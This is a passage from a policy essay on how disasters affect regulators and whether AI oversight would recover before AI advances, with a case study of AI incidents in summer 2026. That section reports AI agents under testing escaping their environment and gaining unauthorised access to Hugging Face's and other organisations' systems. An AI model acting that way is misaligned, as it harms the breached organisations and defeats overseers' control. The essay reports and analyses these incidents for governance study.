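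Distrust limited the effect of the authority's approval. In March 2016 a district court ordered two reactors at Takahama to stop operating, although the authority had approved them, and a higher court did not lift the order until a year later. The authority could still reject reactors, and in November 2024 it rejected one under the new standards for the first time, because an active fault might run beneath it. But a 2023 law returned some of the authority's influence to the industry ministry by giving the ministry control over how long reactors may operate. One of the authority's five commissioners opposed the change.

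### What the three cases have in common

Four conditions might explain why these disasters strengthened regulators. The table compares the three cases with COVID-19 in the United States.

| | Thalidomide | 2008 crisis (US) | Fukushima | COVID-19 (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the government keep working? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whom did people blame? | The drug companies | Banks and their regulators | The operator and the old regulator | Often health agencies and governors |
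| Was a reform ready? | Yes, a bill | In part | An old idea, but no bill | Yes, but to limit health powers |
| Was the cause clear? | Yes | Disputed | Mostly | Disputed |
| Time from shock to main law | 3 months from the news story | 22 months from the failure of Lehman Brothers | 15 months | Limits began within about a year |

A clear cause seems to matter least, since regulators gained power after the 2008 financial crisis even though economists still argue about what caused it. Having a bill already written speeds reform, but Japan strengthened its regulator without one. Such a bill can also work against a regulator, as after COVID-19, when many state legislators had at hand a conservative group's model bill for restricting health officials.

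Blame better explains why COVID-19 turned out differently. In 1962 the FDA had protected people without asking anything of them, whereas health agencies in 2020 closed businesses and schools. Even so, some states expanded health powers after COVID-19, and in December 2022 Congress created a pandemic preparedness office in the White House. The Trump administration left that office with almost no staff in 2025.

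These conditions come from cases chosen because regulators gained power, so those cases cannot test them. The 2017 theft of data on about 147 million Americans from the credit bureau Equifax suggests that meeting the conditions does not guarantee a stronger regulator. The theft did not damage the government, everyone could see which company was at fault, and members of Congress had been proposing data security laws for years. Congress made it free for people to freeze their credit files but passed no general data security law.

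The scale of these disasters is a more serious limitation. Thalidomide, the banking crisis and Fukushima caused great suffering, but none killed a noticeable share of the population or stopped a national government from functioning. They show that a working state can learn from a disaster, but not what a state would do after losing ministries and civil servants, as Haiti did in 2010.

### When AI itself causes the catastrophe

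A catastrophe caused by AI would meet these conditions better than a pandemic or a war. It would make AI an urgent political issue, and people would have an obvious company to blame. After a nuclear exchange, few people would hold the AI agency responsible, but legislators would have little time for it. The agency could lose staff and money and gain nothing in return.

If government testers had examined the system and raised no alarm, or if prominent scientists had called it safe, they might be blamed along with the developer, as Japan's old nuclear agency was. Britain had a similar experience with BSE, a fatal cattle disease. Ministers insisted for years that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a burger on camera. In 1996 the government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Four years later, under a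 new government, an independent Food Standards Agency took over food safety.

A better regulator can replace discredited officials. This would be harder in AI because so few people have the skills. Japan's nuclear authority drew most of its first staff from the agency it replaced. A government that closed a discredited AI testing body would have to rehire many of the same people or start again with beginners. It might also punish testers who had no power to stop the system.

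### Whether a warning teaches more than one lesson

A warning shot is a harmful event that prompts a society to prepare for a worse one. In his essay for GiveWell, Beckstead doubted that warning shots help much, because people learn only about the kind of danger they experienced. Campaigners can still use the 1918 influenza to argue for protection against pandemics, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He added that hundreds of millions of deaths would be an extremely large loss to suffer for better preparation against a worse disaster of the same kind.

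Soeren Mindermann objected in the comments that the 1918 influenza was a poor example because it was not a global coordination problem, whereas many other global risks seem to require countries to act together. He thought a catastrophe caused by countries failing to coordinate would be more likely to prepare them for the next coordination problem, even if the danger were different. Beckstead replied that failed coordination had probably played a major part in many devastating wars, but those wars did not seem to have made countries much better at coordinating on climate change.

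Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents that could affect them. Governments had learned to coordinate better, but only on nuclear power. The Second World War had a broader effect because it led governments to create the United Nations, through which they negotiated the 1992 climate convention. Emissions kept rising, so governments had an institution they could use for many kinds of problems but were willing to use it for far fewer.

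If Beckstead is right, a pandemic would improve preparation for pandemics but do little for AI oversight, which would still suffer from any loss of staff, money or trust. Mindermann's argument applies best to a catastrophe clearly caused by rivalry between countries. Even then, Tomasik's worry about conflict counts against the argument, because countries that had just harmed one another might trust each other less.

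### The AI incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Nobody died, so these incidents are a small test of how governments respond to harm from AI.

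| 2026 | Response | Link to the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on voluntary government testing | None; it came first |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act introduced in the House | Two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
| August | EU gains enforcement powers over AI models | None; a 2024 law had set the date |
| 3 September | House bill on security standards for AI agents | A response to the July breach |
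| 29 September | Voluntary White House accord with six companies | Probably one cause among several |
| 14 October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands documents | They shaped an inquiry already under way |
| 6 November | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Direct |
| 19 November | House members form an AI safety caucus | Founders cited the July breach |

The clearest effects of the July breach are new House bills, which *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) and *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) present as responses to it. The kill switch bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a powerful system, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026),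 the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. The bill was still in committee in late November.

Work on the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, began before the breach. The bill would require independent audits and incident reports, and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill itself to June, while Broadband Breakfast says it grew out of a June draft. The second account is more plausible, because the House numbers its bills in order and this one comes just after the Kill Switch Act. The incidents may still have changed its contents. *November 2026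 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the bill's Democratic co-author was expanding the section on reporting safety incidents.

Some proposals had other causes. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators were working on a bipartisan safety bill in September, and that people familiar with the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated it. The researcher had resigned over fears that AI was getting out of control, so the incidents may have contributed indirectly to the bill.

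The FTC's investigation is also hard to attribute to the security incidents. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links tougher enforcement to the wave of breaches, and Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026) notes the scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. But Axios also reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July breach. The incidents did give the commission more to investigate, and its October demands covered them along with privacy policies and safeguards, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports.

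The incidents probably contributed to the White House accord, since the signatories promised controls to stop their models from hacking other systems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page agreement that also provides for internal teams, outside auditors and independent board committees. The companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an auditor by the end of the month, and will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation, so the accord may have reduced the pressure for a law.

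Europe could use legal powers straight away because it had already legislated. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the European Commission first asked all the major developers how they used outside experts to test their models. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed the legally required reports but that officials had learned of some cases from the press. She also suggested that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

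*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the case as the first test of those powers. Lawyers disagree about whether the law covers the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups were still urging European leaders in late November to support full enforcement.

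American politics had shifted by then. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined fear of AI with anger about data centres, which many voters associate with higher electricity bills, so the poll can't isolate the incidents' effect on voters. The new caucus has some support from both parties, with seven Republicans among its 26 founding members (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

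The American testing body, CAISI, shows less sign of having become stronger. By November it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how recent changes in the center's leadership and staff have affected its capacity and independence.

The incidents met the conditions for reform fairly well, since the government was unharmed, the companies were plainly responsible, and a draft law already existed. But President Kennedy supported the 1962 drug law and President Obama supported Dodd-Frank, whereas President Trump opposes broad AI legislation and can veto bills from the new Congress. Five months is also a short time to pass a law. Only the drug law passed faster, and it took injuries to thousands of children abroad to get it passed.

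A new law might still depend on capacity the government does not have. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill, introduced on 10 November, that would make developers submit powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Until Congress changed the law in 1962, drug companies could similarly start selling a new drug after 60 days if the regulator had not acted.

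## Whether oversight would recover before AI advances

Governments can usually repair the damage a disaster does to their agencies. The damage makes AI more dangerous only if powerful systems arrive before the repairs are finished. A catastrophe might also slow AI development, which would give officials more time. American health agencies lost experienced staff, public trust and some legal powers because of COVID-19, but the pandemic did not noticeably slow AI. After a similar disaster, AI would probably advance before oversight recovered. A war that stopped the supply of advanced chips might slow AI enough for oversight to recover first.

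### Comparing the two delays

If a catastrophe sets oversight back by more years than it delays AI, oversight will be less prepared when AI reaches a given level of capability than it would have been without the catastrophe. The number of years it is behind will be the setback minus the delay. If the delay is longer than the setback, oversight will be better prepared.

Suppose a catastrophe strikes in 2028, and AI would otherwise have reached some dangerous level in 2032. If the catastrophe sets oversight back four years (R = 4) and delays AI by one year (D = 1), AI reaches that level in 2033, when oversight is only as good as it would have been in 2029 without the catastrophe. That is three years behind the oversight that would have been in place in 2032. If the catastrophe instead delays AI by five years (D = 5), AI reaches the level in 2037, when oversight is as good as it would have been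 in 2033, a year ahead of the 2032 level.

R is the setback that remains when the AI arrives. A young agency that takes four years to regain its old size has not fully recovered, because it would have kept growing during those years. It stays four years behind where it would have been unless it grows faster than it did before the catastrophe.

D depends on the fastest developer still working anywhere in the world. If Chinese developers were close behind, a disaster confined to the United States might hardly delay AI, even if it closed every American laboratory.

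### How long oversight might take to recover

Economies sometimes recover quickly. American output was back to its pre-pandemic level by early 2021, about a year after COVID-19 struck. Banking crises do more lasting damage. Reinhart and Rogoff studied 100 of them and found that income per person took about eight years on average to return to its earlier peak.

Government agencies can take longer to recover than the economy. Ten years after the 2008 recession ended, American local health departments had regained only about a sixth of the jobs they had lost. Even the hypothetical agency that could hire freely after one bad year took six years to regain its experienced staff.

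Writing rules again would also take time. Pahlka (2024), in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, cites a government audit that found American agencies take four years on average to make a rule that requires public consultation. She also describes how slowly agencies hire technical staff. In 2017 a Pentagon team invited Jack Cable, who had beaten 600 other researchers in its contest to find security flaws, to apply for a job. The personnel office rejected him because it did not recognise the programming tools on his CV, and the Pentagon hired him only after increasingly senior officials intervened.

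The United Kingdom's experience is more encouraging because it shows that a government can build a testing body from almost nothing in about a year. The UK announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, and by May 2024 the taskforce's successor had published its first results from testing models. But the taskforce had £100 million, the prime minister's support, and recruits from companies and universities that no disaster had damaged.

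These cases suggest that the recovery time, R, is perhaps one to six years if an agency loses only staff and money. The recovery of trust and legal powers is less predictable. The CDC's rating recovered after the 2014 Ebola scare but not after COVID-19, and an agency may never regain a legal power it has lost.

### What would slow AI down

Judging by the main statistics, COVID-19 did not slow AI. Stanford University's AI Index, an annual collection of data on the field, reports that private investment in AI rose by about 9% in 2020 and more than doubled in 2021. The number of AI journal articles grew by about a third in 2020, faster than in the previous year. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips for training AI, more than doubled its data-centre sales in the financial year that began in January 2020, partly by buying another company.

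Conditions during the COVID-19 pandemic favored AI development. Computer scientists could work from home, whereas biologists and chemists lost much more research time because their laboratories closed. People bought more digital services, and very low interest rates made it cheap to invest. The chip shortage that began in late 2020 mainly hurt carmakers, which use older types of chip. Conditions might be worse for AI in a future pandemic if interest rates were high, or if enough people died to stop factories and power stations.

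The table sets out what different shocks might do. Its last column is guesswork, since no catastrophe has yet interrupted AI on this scale.

| Shock | Chips | Electricity | Investment | Researchers | Guess at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic like COVID-19 | Some shortages | Little change | May rise | Work from home | About zero |
| Pandemic that kills 10% of people | Factories lack staff | Frequent cuts | Collapses | Many die or stop work | 1–5 years |
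| War over Taiwan | Most advanced supply stops | Little change elsewhere | Moves to defence | Some join military projects | 1–4 years |
| Financial crash | Orders fall | Easier to get | Collapses | Layoffs | 1–3 years |
| Large cyberattack | Weeks of lost output | Cuts for days or weeks | Dips briefly | Switch to repairs | Under a year |

A war over Taiwan could delay AI progress for a long time because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips and its factories would take years to replace. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of these chips, announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there only in late 2024.

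Developers would still have the chips they already owned. If half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods, four years without new chips would delay progress by two years, so D would be 2. D would be larger if finding better methods also required more chips for experiments, which it probably does.

A financial crash would hurt AI developers badly because they rely on investors to pay for expansion. American venture capital fell by about four-fifths between 2000 and 2003, after the dot-com boom. But much of what the boom had built survived, including fibre-optic cables that later companies bought cheaply. Data centres would likewise survive a crash.

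Cyberattacks do less lasting damage unless they destroy equipment. In 2017, malware disabled the computer network of the shipping company Maersk, which rebuilt it in ten days. Power cuts are worse for chip factories. After a winter storm cut power in Texas in February 2021, Samsung's factory in Austin took more than a month to return to normal. Even that delay would be short compared with an R of several years.

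### How fast AI is advancing

The best-known measure of how fast AI is advancing comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the measure. Later estimates were nearer four months. In November 2026 METR published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a press report that puts the latest doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best models at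 about a working week.

The difference between doubling times of four and seven months becomes large over several years. At four months, four years contain 12 doublings, which multiply the horizon by 4,096. At seven months, they contain just under seven, which multiply it by about 116. If models started with tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, at the faster rate they would end up completing tasks that take about 80 working years. At the slower rate, those tasks would take a little over two working years. The three-year lag in the first example would contain nine doublings at the faster rate and about five at the slower one.

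The 80-year figure is very rough, because measurements are imprecise even for current models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR could not tell where the model's limit lay because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set.

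Doublings of the time horizon also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

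The test tasks are also tidier than most work, because someone has to be able to check the answers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data on AI research tasks inside two companies. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. This is partly because METR times capable programmers who are new to a task, and an expert in the area might finish it up to ten times faster.

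OpenAI's own figures look better at a lower standard of success. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed alone doubled in seven months, from an estimated 23% in March to 46% in October. However, an agent that fails about half the time is much less useful than one that fails a fifth of the time.

If AI's performance on real work is a tenth of its performance on the benchmark, the lag is only about 13 months when performance doubles every four months. Whether the doubling continues matters much more. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies had less room to increase spending on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Naam thinks progress on real tasks is already much slower than forecast.

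Other evidence suggests that AI is speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, and METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR warned that its comparison period might have been unusually slow, and that tests with checkable answers may exaggerate the improvement.

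METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Other kinds of spending remain a possible cause, and Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano consider them a large part of the explanation. Some of Anthropic's acceleration also came from catching up with rivals.

If the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI would advance as far during a four-year setback to oversight as it previously would have in eight years. AI can speed up developers' research, but it cannot help a regulator make a parliament vote sooner or turn a recruit into an experienced inspector within weeks.

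Some forecasters think there may be almost no time left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, expects AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people in the AI safety community still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, and that many of the premises behind such forecasts are disputed.

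If AI advances very quickly, a catastrophe is also less likely to come first. If the chance of a severe catastrophe is 1% a year, there is about a 3% chance of one within three years and an 18% chance within twenty. If dangerous AI is three years away, a government will probably not suffer such a catastrophe before then, but if it does, it will have very little time to recover.

### Whether extra time would help

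Delaying AI helps only if people use the extra time well. In his essay for GiveWell, Beckstead doubted that they could do much with it, arguing that decades before a technology arrives, it is hard to know what preparation it will require or which parts of the work others will neglect. Much of the work becomes easier as the technology gets closer. The quality of the people and institutions in charge matters whatever form the technology takes. A catastrophe that delayed AI but left worse people in charge would therefore probably do more harm than good.

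Mindermann objected that the extra time could improve people and institutions. If societies have become more peaceful and better governed over the centuries, they might be better still if AI arrived later. He added that anyone who expects institutions to be too weak when AI arrives might even see a catastrophe as the only way to a good outcome, because it could delay AI by another few hundred years.

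Beckstead accepted that a catastrophe might give institutions longer to improve, but he saw no clear reason why it would slow technology more than it slowed social progress, which amounts to doubting that D would exceed R. He also thought civilisation was likely to be reasonably well prepared on its existing course, so a major disruption could increase the risk by more than it could reduce it.

Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, could not settle the question either. Slower technological progress might leave more time to think about its dangers, but faster progress could make people richer and less hostile to one another, and give them better ways to monitor new inventions.

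Beckstead's point about early preparation was stronger in 2015 than it is now. He was writing about work done decades ahead, when officials had no advanced models to test. Today they can practise on models that companies already sell, so even a year's delay in AI progress could be useful, though much less so to a government that had just lost the staff who test models.

### Whether governments would speed AI up

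D could be negative, because governments sometimes respond to a disaster by speeding up technology. During COVID-19, the United States paid companies to manufacture vaccines before trials had finished, and the first vaccines reached the public within a year. Chip shortages during the pandemic, along with rivalry with China, also led Congress to approve about $52 billion for the American chip industry in 2022, which helped fund new factories.

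A disaster that killed many workers would create strong demand for AI to replace them. Rust noted in a comment on Beckstead's essay that the Black Death encouraged labour-saving inventions. Fear of a rival could have a similar effect even without a war. Tomasik compared this effect to the Space Race, which greatly expanded scientific education. If a government brought AI forward by a year while its oversight was four years behind, the gap would be five years.

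Officials might also relax safety checks to get useful systems sooner. In March 2020 the FDA allowed companies to sell COVID-19 antibody tests without its review. Many proved inaccurate, and in May it began requiring companies to submit evidence of accuracy. The FDA corrected its policy in less than two months, but it had experienced staff and could still order tests off the market. A weakened AI agency might find it much harder to withdraw a system that hospitals or the army relied on.

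In an emergency, governments might restrict AI rather than favour it. If electricity were scarce, they might cut off data centres to keep homes and hospitals supplied. They would be less likely to do this the more obviously AI was helping with the recovery.

### What could replace a weakened agency

Foreign regulators could provide some of the lost oversight. The European Union already has powers over American developers that sell models in Europe, but it would need American cooperation to inspect a laboratory in California. A developer could also avoid its rules by keeping a model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a version of its Llama model that could process images. European oversight also depends on European staff, budgets and courts, so it could replace American oversight only after a disaster that spared Europe.

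Private auditors can already do some of what government testers do. METR has about 30 employees, gets most of its money from charitable foundations and receives free computing credits from AI companies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Its work has given it expertise, and it has been willing to criticise a developer. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with AI research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and poorly designed questions.

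An auditor without legal powers sees and publishes only what the company permits. In the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the removal meant outsiders had to take METR's judgement largely on trust.

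A government could solve much of this problem by giving auditors a legal right of access and receiving the secret evidence itself. It would then need officials who could understand the evidence and act on it. The same disaster could also affect private auditors. METR's office is in Berkeley, which lies on a major earthquake fault, and OpenAI and Anthropic are across the bay in San Francisco.

Developers' own rules would formally remain in place if a government agency were lost, and developers might tighten them without a government order. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and that it rose faster after the Hugging Face breach in July.

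However, the company decides whether it has complied. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought from reading the November report that Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

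Competition makes voluntary restraint harder. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September, in the middle of the period when METR found that his own company had sped up. A working state can apply the same rule to every developer, so that a cautious company does not lose business to a reckless one. It can also punish false reports. OpenAI itself argues that the law should require developers to measure and publish how much AI is accelerating their research.

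Officials could also use AI to do more with fewer people. Some of the work looks suitable. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, which is close to what an inspector might want to do. AI models are much worse at deciding what to look for, a skill that an agency would be short of if it had lost its best testers. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

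Pahlka thinks governments need competent staff to use AI well, and that having such staff matters far more than the wording of the rules. Without them, she argues, sensible guidance turns into rigid prohibitions as it passes down a bureaucracy. One official who had heard that AI was risky told researchers that certain health data programmes could not use "algorithms", a word that covers almost any calculation by computer.

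The tools are expensive too. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. If 25 officials used as much for 250 days a year, the bill would be $15 million a year, half of what the America First Policy Institute says CAISI has received since 2024. An agency could use far less or negotiate a discount, but the sellers would be the companies it was supposed to inspect, and they could raise the price or withdraw the service. To avoid depending on them, the agency would need its own computers, a model it could run without the developer's permission, and engineers to maintain both.
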